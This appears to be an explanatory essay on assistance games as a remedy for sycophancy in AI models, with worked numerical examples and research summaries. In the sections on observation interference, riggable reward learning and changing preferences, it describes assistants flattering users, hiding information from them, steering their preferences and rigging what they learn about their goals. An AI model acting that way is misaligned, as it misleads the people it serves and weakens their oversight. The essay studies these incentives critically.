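new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × P(the human's action | s, θ)

The last factor is the human model, the machine's assumption about how a person's behaviour depends on what she wants.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the two players can do as well as possible even if the machine's behaviour depends only on the current state and its belief about θ. They also show that finding the best pair of strategies amounts to a planning problem for a single decision-maker who can't see θ. This is still hard, but much easier than the general problem of two players with private information.

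### Approval as evidence

In this game, a thumbs-up is one of the human's actions. It can change the machine's belief about her goal, but her actual goal determines the reward. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive people, because fooling someone into approving does not increase the reward.

Suppose people show an assistant their business plans, and 70% want it to name the faults while 30% want reassurance. The table gives invented figures for what each kind of answer is worth to them and how often they give it a thumbs-up.

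| | Users who want faults named (70%) | Users who want reassurance (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of criticism | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Value of praise | −1 | 1 | −0.4 |
| Thumbs-up for criticism | 60% | 30% | 51% |
| Thumbs-up for praise | 80% | 90% | 83% |

An assistant that maximises approval praises every plan, because praise gets a thumbs-up 83% of the time and criticism only 51%. Collecting ratings only from people who want to hear a plan's faults would not change this, because they also approve of praise more often than criticism. An assistant that maximises the value of its answers criticises, because criticism has an average value of 0.7 and praise −0.4.

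Now suppose that one user has already given two thumbs-ups for praise. The assistant's odds that she wants the faults named become

(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.8 / 0.9)² ≈ 1.84

so its belief falls from 70% to about 65%. Criticism is now worth 0.65 and praise about −0.30, and the assistant still criticises. The thumbs-ups make little difference because both groups usually like praise.

Other reactions are more informative. Users who want the faults named are twice as likely as the others to give praise a thumbs-down, so a single thumbs-down for praise would raise the assistant's initial belief that the user wants this from 70% to 82%. Three thumbs-downs in a row for criticism would instead lower that initial belief to about 30%, and the assistant would switch to praise. It responds to ratings only as far as they help it distinguish the two kinds of user.

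The assistant's first answer doesn't depend on its uncertainty. Russell points out that a machine that can get no further evidence about a goal can average over the possibilities and treat the result as a fixed objective. An assistant told to maximise average value, which is 0.7 for criticism and −0.4 for praise, would also have criticised the first plan. At that stage, the improvement comes entirely from scoring answers by their value to users. Uncertainty starts to matter when the assistant can learn from a user's reactions and adapt to her.

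The same reasoning applies to misleading people. In Lang and colleagues' software example, an assistant scored on the user's actual goal would score higher by leaving the error message where she could see it.

The argument also applies to an assistant that tries to change people, provided that their goals stay fixed, as the original definition of the game assumes. An assistant that persuaded a careful reader to stop expecting sources would get more approval, but its answers would still be scored by what she had wanted all along. Russell adds that a machine in an assistance game will generally avoid altering parts of the world whose value to people it doesn't know. If that caution extended to a person's tastes and opinions, the machine would have a further reason not to change them.

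### Asking questions and accepting correction

An uncertain assistant may also do better to ask what a user wants before it answers. If it knew for certain which group each user belonged to, it could always give the answer worth 1, raising the average from 0.7 to 1. A perfectly reliable reply from the user is therefore worth 0.3, and the assistant should ask if the time and annoyance to the user would subtract less than that.

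People's replies are less reliable than this. Suppose 90% of people who want to hear about faults say so, but 40% of those who want reassurance also ask for honest criticism because it sounds more grown-up. Acting on the replies would raise the average value only from 0.7 to 0.74, so the question would be worth asking only if asking it lowered that value by less than 0.04.

Rohin Shah, who was lead author on *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), explained the advantages of this approach over reward learning on the podcast TalkRL. In reward learning, one part of a system works out what people want and another part acts on that conclusion. In an assistance game, a single system does both, so it can plan around what it expects to learn later. In his example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice while she is at work. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry,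 but all three need the same crust, so it can make the crust, wait for her to come home and then ask about the filling.

Combining the two parts also helps the robot choose its questions. A robot trying to learn everything about Alice's preferences might ask where she would like to hide if aliens landed, but one that also plans its own actions can leave that question until a landing seems likely. Finally, the robot can learn by watching her. If she starts collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl without being told.

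A system can ask for help without becoming less effective in the long run. In *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell (2025) study machines that can make irreparable mistakes but can ask for help. They prove that, in their setting, any algorithm that avoids catastrophe this way also earns high reward, with an average shortfall per step that shrinks towards zero.

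Accepting correction follows from similar reasoning. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues consider a machine that can act immediately, switch itself off, or tell a person what it plans to do and let her decide. If U is the value of the action to her, the machine's incentive to let her decide is

(expected value if she decides) − max(expected value of U, 0)

Suppose an agent has drafted a resignation letter for a woman who hopes to open a café. The agent estimates a 60% chance that sending the letter is worth 10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Sending it immediately is therefore worth 2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the agent shows her the letter and she can tell whether sending it would be good for her, she will approve it only if it would, so showing it is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. This is 4 more than sending it immediately,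 which gives the agent an incentive to let her decide.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a machine's incentive to let a person stop it is never negative if the person chooses rationally. The incentive is positive whenever the machine is uncertain whether its action would be good or bad for her. Her refusal shows that the action would have been bad for her, so the machine loses nothing by being stopped.

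This result holds only if her decision depends on what is good for her. If she approved letters by tossing a coin, showing her the letter would be worth only 1, and the agent would do better to send it without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. The case for deference therefore assumes that people are reasonably good at choosing what serves them, and that the machine's model of them accurately reflects how good they are at it.

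Accepting correction is different from giving in to every objection. Suppose an assistant is 90% sure of a factual answer, and users object to 10% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. An objection should lower its confidence to 75%, which is a reason to check the answer but not to abandon it. Claude 1.3, by contrast, gave in almost every time users questioned a correct answer.

An assistance game also gives people a reason to teach the robot what they value. In an example from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a woman makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose she values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. If only her own output mattered, she would make two staples. But the robot may then conclude that she strongly prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her, when 50 of each would be worth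 50. By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 and shows the robot that she values them about equally. A user who enjoys a compliment but wants more useful answers in future has a similar reason to withhold her thumbs-up.

### AssistanceZero

For years, researchers had solved assistance games only in very simple settings, typically with around ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues, including Russell, built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals in a version of the computer game Minecraft. A person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant cannot see, while the assistant tries to help. The space measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, with ten types of block. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1 point, whichever player makes it.

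The researchers first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. PPO could build a house when it knew the blueprint but was almost useless as an assistant. They think the reward was too noisy, because it depended partly on the human's actions and because even a sensible guess about the blueprint was often wrong. Early in training, placing blocks usually lost points, so the assistant learned to build little or nothing.

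Their own method, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, a system that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict both the hidden blueprint and the human's next action. The assistant uses these predictions to search possible sequences of moves for one that should help. The table shows average results with a simulated human on houses that had not appeared in training.

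| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | House built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, basic version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

To get the best result from PPO, the researchers rewarded the assistant only for its own actions and added an incentive to place correct blocks. They warn that rewarding an assistant only for its own actions could be dangerous, because it may gain by preventing the human from doing any work. A shared reward removes the incentive to interfere, since a correct block brings the same reward whoever places it.

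The assistant also needed a good model of human behavior. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. Some assumed that people pursue their goals almost perfectly, and these predicted real players' actions poorly and built houses much faster than people do. The researchers chose a model that combined planning with imitation of real players, based on 18 recorded sessions with five people.

They then tested the resulting assistant on 16 real players. After a practice round, each player built the same house alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human helper, and with an assistant trained to imitate such a helper. Players needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. AssistanceZero also learned well from corrections. In one case,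 it built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

The experiment shows that a machine can learn to act usefully under uncertainty about a very large number of goals. It does not show that assistance games work better than RLHF, because the researchers found no easy way to apply RLHF to the task and compared their assistant only with imitation-based training.

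Building houses in Minecraft does not test flattery either, because the assistant could move around and place or break blocks but could not praise anyone. During training, the computer scored each block against the blueprint, so the assistant could not have earned anything by pleasing the player. The developers of a chat assistant have no blueprint of what each user wants and would need a substitute.

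There are also theoretical limits on how well assistance games can work. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, studies a repeated game in which the human sees the state of the world and the assistant sees only the human's actions. It presents the first efficient learning methods for this setting that guarantee the two players, on average over time, at least about 63% of what the best joint strategy would have earned. It also proves that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable, though particular games may allow much better results. The guarantee requires the human to follow a suitable learning method, which ordinary users may not do.

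### Attempts with language models

Using an assistance game does not necessarily mean giving up human feedback. Shah distinguishes how developers train a system from what the trained system does, and says that feedback could train a system to behave as if it were playing an assistance game. The difficulty is designing training that rewards this behaviour.

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch one way to do it. Developers would collect many written descriptions of tasks people might want help with. One language model would play a user with one of these tasks, and the assistant would talk to it without seeing the description. Another model would then read the description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. For programming tasks, hidden tests could replace the judge.

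In the café example, the description might specify that the user wants to know whether she can afford to open. The simulated user might be delighted to hear that her budget was thorough, but the judge would mark the answer down for missing the rent. The description serves the same purpose as the Minecraft blueprint. Because the reward covers the whole conversation, the assistant also has a reason to ask questions early. Laidlaw and colleagues expect this scheme to reduce the incentive for deception, a weaker claim than their general one that assistance games remove it. The scheme depends on the judge, and on whoever writes the descriptions knowing what users want.

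*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a working system that applies the framework to existing language models without further training. At each turn, REVOIR has a language model propose several interpretations of the user's request and weight them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates replies the user might give to a clarifying question and estimates how much each would improve its answer. It asks the question only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden on the user of reading and replying.

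The researchers tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks in which users had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. When given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the hidden preferences. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask useful questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about 6 points better than a system that always asked.

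In a separate test on ambiguous questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let users correct an answer after receiving it. With a small Llama model, REVOIR then needed fewer questions and corrections in total because it could sometimes answer first and learn from the correction, while every other method needed more. More thinking time did not produce the same behaviour in ordinary reasoning models, which generally asked for less clarification as their reasoning effort increased and seemed to spend the extra effort composing an answer.

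These results support the part of Russell's case about questions and corrections, but they are not evidence about flattery. The tasks measured whether an answer was correct or a meal met someone's preferences, and nobody tried to win praise or had a mistaken opinion to defend. The users were simulated, and the researchers describe testing with real people as an important next step. REVOIR also uses a language model to estimate how good an answer would be, so any bias in that model towards agreeable answers could affect the estimates.

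Other researchers have trained models to ask better questions without building a full assistance game. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) trains models to consider the downside of asking a question by having them practise with each other. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes that agents should ask a question only when it is likely to reduce uncertainty about the user's goal and help complete the task. According to the paper, existing training data tends to reward fluent wording, so models fall back on safe, generic questions. Such a question, like an empty compliment, may please a rater without telling the assistant anything.

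*CLAIM* (2026) gives the same request to several language models and measures how much their answers differ in meaning. If the answers diverge, it treats the request as ambiguous and uses it to train a model to ask for clarification. This should work well for a question with two possible subjects. But if every model praises the café plan, the request looks clear, even though none of the models has found out whether the owner wanted praise. Uncertainty about what a request means is only part of the uncertainty Russell has in mind.

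Liang and colleagues address a different part of the problem. They collected ratings from simulated shoppers after a delay, which makes approval better evidence of whether a customer got what she wanted.

In the business-plan example, suppose that users who want criticism wait to rate praise until their plans have run into trouble. The share of them who give praise a thumbs-up might fall from 80% to 20%. If the other figures stay the same, a thumbs-down for praise raises the uncertain assistant's belief that a user wants criticism from 70% to 95%, instead of to 82%. But only 41% of all users would then approve of praise, compared with 51% for criticism, so an assistant that maximised approval would criticise too. In a case like this, a company could reduce flattery by changing when it asks for ratings, without building an assistance game.

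## The case that uncertainty only moves the problem

The assistant in the business-plan example resisted flattery because it knew how often each kind of user approves of praise. It also had a fixed goal to learn, since nothing it did could change what a user wanted. Real assistants can't count on either condition. Sceptics argue that an assistance game removes the reward for flattery from the objective, but that flattery returns through the game's assumptions. Much of the work behind this argument comes from Russell's collaborators, and he co-wrote two of the papers.

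### The assistant's model of people

Suppose the assistant has one figure wrong. In fact 80% of the users who want faults named still give praise a thumbs-up, but the assistant assumes that only 20% do. A developer could make this mistake by measuring approval after users' plans had run into trouble, as in the delayed-rating example, and then letting users rate answers straight away. When a user gives two thumbs-ups for praise, the assistant's odds that she wants the faults named become

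(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.2 / 0.9)² ≈ 0.12

so its belief falls from 70% to about 10%. It now values praise at 0.79 and criticism at 0.10, and it flatters her with confidence. With the right figure, its belief would have fallen only to 65% and it would have criticised.

More ratings don't necessarily expose the mistake. The assistant predicts that 41% of all users will approve of praise, but 83% do. A developer who compared those figures would see that something was wrong. But an assistant that keeps its model of people fixed, and updates only its estimate of how many want reassurance, will arrive at an estimate of 90%, because that share fits the ratings exactly. Carroll and colleagues cite earlier proofs that learning people's biases from their behaviour is impossible in general.

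RLHF already includes a model of the human. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) describes RLHF as an algorithm for solving an assistance game. In this version of the game, the person's only action is to pick the better of two answers, and the assistant then maximises an estimate of her goal. The human model is the formula used to fit reward models, σ(r₁ − r₂), which assumes that people are more likely to choose an answer the more it is worth to them. It doesn't account for people choosing an answer because it flatters them, so their liking for flattery counts as evidence that flattery is valuable.

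If RLHF is a way of solving an assistance game, the assistance-game framework alone can't remove the incentives for deception that concern Laidlaw and colleagues. The improvement has to come from a better model of the human, from richer evidence than a choice between two answers, or from keeping the uncertainty that a reward model discards when it returns a single score.

Existing chat assistants seem to misjudge what people want. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, asked language models to describe what a user was probably looking for. For posts asking whether the writer was in the wrong, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro used the phrase "seeking validation" in more than a quarter of their answers. The researchers also had models assess eight real transcripts of delusional conversations, each more than 500 turns long. As the conversations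 went on, GPT-4o and Gemini increasingly assumed the user wanted support or validation.

Cheng and colleagues then found patterns of internal activity in two Llama models that corresponded to these assumptions, and strengthened or weakened those patterns while the models were writing. Weakening the assumption that a user wanted validation or emotional support reduced flattery. An automated measure of answer quality fell by about 10% at most, compared with more than 50% when the researchers suppressed sycophancy directly. The method had much less effect on agreement with factual mistakes, perhaps because a better idea of what a user wants doesn't give a model knowledge it lacks.

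The researchers suggest that models learn these assumptions from conversations between people. They showed crowdworkers statements worded to invite reassurance. When the statements were addressed to another person, 94% thought the speaker mainly wanted reassurance or comfort. When participants imagined saying the same things to an AI, a smaller majority of 58% expected that kind of reply. A model that learned from human conversation would therefore overestimate how often its users want comfort.

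A model that assumes users want validation doesn't always flatter them. *Social Priors* (2026) compared several models on 300 requests for advice. One model was more likely than the others to assume that users wanted validation rather than objectivity, but it was no more sycophantic.

#### How accurate the model has to be

Defenders of Russell's approach can reply that a human model doesn't have to be perfect. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one result that supports the sceptics and one that supports the defenders. The first is that a tiny error in the model can lead a machine to infer a badly wrong goal. For this to happen, though, the person must depart from the model at exactly the actions the machine happens to observe, which the researchers consider unlikely in practice. The second result is that, under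 certain conditions,

expected squared error in the inferred goal ≤ (2/c) × average error in the human model

The constant c is larger when different goals lead to more sharply different behaviour. The main condition is, roughly, that making an option more valuable never makes a person more likely to choose something she had already come to like less. If she prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better won't make her more likely to choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues found simple cases that break this condition. But in their experiments with small simulated worlds and a spacecraft-landing game, including some with data from real players, small errors in the model of the human did not produce large errors in the inferred goal.

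The assistant in the business-plan example can also tolerate some error. In fact, 80% of the users who want faults named approve of praise, but after two thumbs-ups the assistant still criticises as long as it assumes a figure of at least 42%. The effect of an error grows with each thumbs-up, however. An assistant that assumed 60% would switch to praise after four in a row, while one with the right figure would need fourteen. Both groups of users also readily give thumbs-ups for praise, so c is small for this kind of evidence.

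*Human irrationality* (2021) found that people's irrationality did far less harm to a machine's inferences about their goals than wrongly assuming the standard model of choice. The irrationality sometimes even helped. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward because she doesn't see a larger one further away. A robot that assumes she can see both concludes that the larger one is worth little more to her. A user could mislead an assistant in the same way by giving praise a thumbs-up before she discovers what is wrong with her plan.

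Developers can also choose which way to err. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines mistakes about which options a person had. In the worst case, such a mistake makes a robot infer the opposite of what the person wants, but other mistakes do much less harm. For flattery, the safer mistake is to overestimate how much everyone likes praise. If the assistant assumed that both groups approved of praise 90% of the time, a thumbs-up would leave its belief at 70% and it would keep criticising. But it could never learn from thumbs-ups that someone wanted reassurance.

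An assistance game therefore moves this part of the problem from the objective to the human model, and probably reduces it. Developers can test a human model against evidence other than approval, such as whether a user's plan succeeded. If they test it only on how well it predicts thumbs-ups, they may get the assistant that concluded 90% of people want reassurance.

### What people get to see

An assistant that shares a user's goal has a strong reason to show her its failures. In one example from Emmons and colleagues, an assistant tries to install CUDA, software for running programs on graphics chips, on a machine that isn't keeping a log. The installation works half the time. The user decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5 on average, so she is better off skipping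 it, which is worth 0. If the assistant turns on logging first, she runs the experiment only when the installation has worked, which raises the average from 0 to 0.5.

But even an assistant whose goals exactly match a person's may sometimes withhold information from her. Emmons and colleagues say that an assistant interferes with a person's observations if it chooses an action that gives her less information than another action with the same effect on the world. They prefer "interference" to "deception" because someone who knows how the assistant behaves can still form accurate beliefs about how likely things are. They identify three incentives to interfere.

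The first incentive arises when the assistant knows something the user doesn't. For example, she may be choosing from a list of available CUDA versions when only the assistant knows which will work with her other software. If it can't tell her, its best policy is to hide the incompatible versions, so that whichever one she picks will work. The incentive disappears if the assistant has no private information or can freely tell her what it knows. If she knows that it hides only the incompatible versions, she learns more from the shortened list than from the full one.

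An assistant may also interfere to learn what the user wants. Suppose a user has to choose between two computers that have ordinary processors and no graphics chips. She cares a great deal about whether a computer has graphics chips and hardly at all about which company made its processor. The assistant will later have to choose a computer for her, but her choice between these two would reveal only which company she prefers. If the assistant makes one of them look as if it had graphics chips, her choice will show whether she wants them. This incentive to interfere disappears if she and the assistant can communicate freely in both directions. It would also disappear if she used her choice as a code for her preference about graphics chips, but Emmons and colleagues consider that implausible without a prior agreement.

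Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study how a person and an assistant could develop such a code through practice. By their formulas, halving the average shortfall from the guaranteed level takes about 16 times as many rounds without prior agreement, but only about four times as many if the two agree on part of the code beforehand.

The last incentive comes from people's mistakes. A user has to choose between two settings for a command. One is worthless, and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show her a long manual that gives the exact value or a short summary that says only which setting is better. Emmons and colleagues assume that she chooses the better setting with probability σ(d), where d is how much more she expects it to be worth than the other.

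- With the summary, the better setting looks worth 4 on average, so she expects a difference of 4 and chooses correctly 98.2% of the time. Her average result is 0.982 × 4 ≈ 3.93.
- With the manual, she knows whether the difference is 1 or 7. She chooses correctly 73.1% of the time in the first case and 99.9% in the second, for an average of about 3.86.

The assistant therefore does slightly better by giving her less information. Neither of them has private information here, so more communication wouldn't remove the incentive. The incentive would disappear if she always made the best use of what she read.

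In a simulated shopping game, the researchers varied how reliably a person chose among five products. When she chose almost at random, the best assistant hid all but one product, in effect making the decision for her. When she chose more reliably, hiding products did more harm because it also lost information that only she had. In a separate comparison, hiding products did not help if the assistant had no information of its own.

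The mistake-prone user is the most relevant to flattery. An assistant reviewing a café plan might leave out three minor faults so that the owner notices that she forgot to budget for rent. If it believed that criticism made her decide badly, it might not mention the rent either. A reader would see praise for a bad plan, even though the assistant wasn't seeking her approval.

Defenders can say that this kind of withholding is meant to benefit the user, and that conversation removes much of the need for it. Emmons and colleagues caution that communication takes time and effort and that people and assistants may misunderstand each other. They suggest that assistants could disclose when they are withholding something and let users override the decision. An assistance game stops rewarding the assistant for winning approval by hiding failures, but the assistant still has to rely on its human model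 to judge how much a person can cope with.

### Learning a goal while pursuing it

A machine that learns its goal while acting on it may be able to influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who can ask only one parent what career to pursue and adopts whatever goal that parent names. Becoming a banker would earn the child a reward of 10 if the goal is to be a banker, and becoming a doctor would earn 1 if the goal is to be a doctor.

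The researchers call a learning process riggable if the learner's actions can change which goal it expects to end up with, on average, and unriggable if they can't. An uninfluenceable process is more strictly defined. Facts about the world determine the goal, and the learner's actions can only reveal those facts. The table shows how the child's situation can fit each description.

| What the child knows beforehand | What choosing a parent does | Type of learning |
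|---|---|---|
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | It decides the career | Riggable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | The odds are even either way, but if the parents disagree, the choice decides the career | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on which career | It only reveals their answer | Uninfluenceable |

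In the first case, the child asks the mother because banking pays better. The child would still ask her if doing so took 1 point off the score under either goal, since 10 − 1 is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues point out that this choice is certain to sacrifice reward, because asking the father would have scored 1 point more under either goal.

An unriggable process can still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that its goal will be for the other side to win. Both goals are still equally likely, so the process is unriggable. But the program will swap them because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

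The learner may also avoid asking. In another test, both parents would have said doctor, and the program had that information. But it gave each goal equal weight until it asked, so going straight for the money appeared to be worth 4.9 points after a small penalty for moving. Asking would have committed it to the doctor's goal, which was worth less than 1 point. It never asked, and its choice scored −0.1 by the doctor's standard. An assistant with this fault might avoid finding out whether a user wanted criticism because criticism is harder to do well.

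Russell's standard assistance game handles this problem well. The person's goal is a fixed fact and the machine updates its beliefs about it by Bayes' rule, so if its model of the person is right, its learning is uninfluenceable. The assistant would gain nothing by asking a leading question, because it would account for the effect of the wording when it interpreted the reply.

That protection can fail if the assistant predicts people's behaviour accurately but misunderstands what it means. Take the assistant that wrongly assumes that 20% of users who want faults named approve of praise, and suppose it has nevertheless learned that 83% of all users do. It knows that praise will probably get a thumbs-up, which would lower its belief that a user wants the faults named from 70% to 34%. A thumbs-down would raise it to 95%. On average, praising her once would bring its belief down to

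0.83 × 34% + 0.17 × 95% ≈ 44%

The process of learning what people want has become riggable, meaning that the assistant can steer what it concludes. If reassurance were easier for the assistant to provide than criticism, it could gain by praising people until it was convinced that they wanted praise. This is plausible for a language model, which may learn to predict people's reactions without learning why they have them.

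Armstrong and colleagues propose a remedy that makes any such process uninfluenceable. If a machine must pursue the goal that someone will write down and put in an envelope in an hour, it has a reason to write the goal itself. It loses that reason if it must instead pursue the goal she would have written if nobody had switched it on, because forging the note would reveal nothing about what she would have written. A chat assistant could similarly aim at what a user would have wanted if she had never talked to it. Penalties on preference shifts in recommenders rely on a similar comparison. Both approaches are difficult because nobody can observe what the user would have been like without the system.

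The researchers also warn that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it is running. This need not rule out the corrections Russell has in mind, such as a user stopping an assistant from sending a letter, because they give the assistant evidence about a fixed goal. But if a company changes how the assistant interprets such evidence, based on conversations the assistant has influenced, the assistant gains a way to affect its own future goals. An assistance game removes the problem if the goal is fixed and the assistant's model of the human is right. Otherwise, developers have to settle more before release, including how the assistant should interpret people's reactions.

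### Goals that change

The standard assistance game assumes that a person's preferences stay the same. Researchers could extend it by including her changing preferences in the state of the world, but they would still have to choose which version of her preferences the assistant should serve. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for making this choice, three of which appeared in the earlier example of Bob and the conspiracy theories.

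| Rule | Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step, as she is then | Changing her pays if her later ratings make up for her early objections |
| Final reward | The person she has become by the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person she was at the start | The system may stop her from changing her mind, or change her to fulfil an old ambition |
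| Natural shifts reward | The versions of her that would have existed without the system | The system may still change her, and ignores improvements it could help her make |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system must not alter how she develops | Often the best permitted policy is to do nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, judging only the next step | Influence that pleases her immediately still pays |
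| Privileged reward | One version chosen as the right one | Someone has to choose it, and serving it may still turn her into someone else |
| ParetoUD | Every version she could become | Often the only permitted policy is to do nothing |

An assistant scored by a person's initial preferences can still have a reason to change the person. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he isn't pursuing it and it would make him unhappy. An assistant that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he comes to hate it. An assistant following the natural shifts rule does the same, because he would have kept his ambition without the assistant. An assistant following the myopic rule also starts him on poetry, because he currently approves of the next step.

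Serving a person's initial preferences can also mean keeping those preferences from changing. In another example, a person and a robot play a cooking game together. She likes delivering finished dishes, but would come to enjoy handling onions if she tried it. A robot that serves her initial preferences therefore has a reason to keep her away from the onions, even when using them would improve their score. An assistant that served the initial preferences of a user who liked flattery could similarly have a reason to keep that user from learning to value criticism.

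A standard assistance game comes closest to the initial-reward rule if the assistant learns a person's goal early and treats it as permanent. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly concludes from Carroll and colleagues' work that inferring goals from demonstrations favours people's early preferences. Such an assistant may hold users to preferences they would otherwise have outgrown.

#### Acting only when every version gains

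Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, allows a system to act only if every version of the person would be at least as well off as if it had done nothing:

value of acting, as judged by version θ ≥ value of doing nothing, as judged by version θ, for every θ

If several policies pass this test, the system picks one for which no other permitted policy would make one version of the person better off without making another worse off. Unlike a ban on influence, this rule allows the assistant to change someone when all her possible selves would welcome the change.

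The rule protects Bob, because his natural self objects to the conspiracy theories. But it also stops the personal trainer from encouraging Diana to exercise, because her tired self objects just as strongly. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that in many settings nothing would pass the test, and say this may be a reason to ask whether the system should exist.

The rule could also keep an honest assistant from giving useful criticism. Suppose hearing about the missing rent is worth 1 to the café owner as she is now, but after months of flattery she would dislike criticism so much that she would value the same comment at −1. Saying nothing is worth 0 to both versions of her. The rule then forbids the assistant from mentioning the rent, because it counts every version of her that could exist, including one that only the assistant's flattery would create. It also forbids praise if her present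 self objects to it. The assistant could mention the rent only if the flattered version of her would be no worse off for hearing about it.

Uncertainty doesn't resolve this conflict, though it can help a system learn a fixed goal. The owner's behaviour is evidence of what each version of her wants, but not of which version should decide. Carroll and colleagues assume that the system already knows every version's preferences and how they change, and they still find no rule that works well in all their examples. They conclude that the difficulty arises because preferences change, not because the system doesn't know them.

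They are nevertheless cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which self should count. They also suggest letting people express preferences about how their preferences change. The café owner could then say she is happy for an assistant to teach her accounting but doesn't want it to make her more sensitive to criticism. This would help if she stated her wishes before the assistant influenced them. An assistance game can remove the direct reward for making people easier to please, but developers still have to decide which changes an assistant may cause or prevent.

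#### Users who want flattery on reflection

Some people may want praise even after careful thought. A retired man who writes poems for pleasure might know that his poems are ordinary and want to hear only what is good about them. If he has considered this and isn't harming himself, praising the poems' real strengths serves him well and isn't sycophantic. The business-plan example already includes users like him, since it assigns praise a value of 1 for the 30% who want reassurance.

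The case is harder if the café owner, on reflection, would rather hear that her budget is complete even though the rent is missing. In an assistance game, truth matters only as much as it matters to her. If she cared more about comfort than about her savings, an assistant that understood her perfectly would tell her the budget was complete. Few people would endorse that trade, and users have been found to expect more objective information from AI than from other people, which suggests that such cases are less common than the behavior of current models implies. But Cheng and colleagues caution that people's stated expectations may not match their actual preferences.

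To stop the assistant from lying to her, developers would have to require it to be honest whatever she wanted, or let some other standard override her wishes. Either choice limits how far the assistant serves her preferences. The better the assistant understood what a user like her wanted, the more likely it would be to flatter her.
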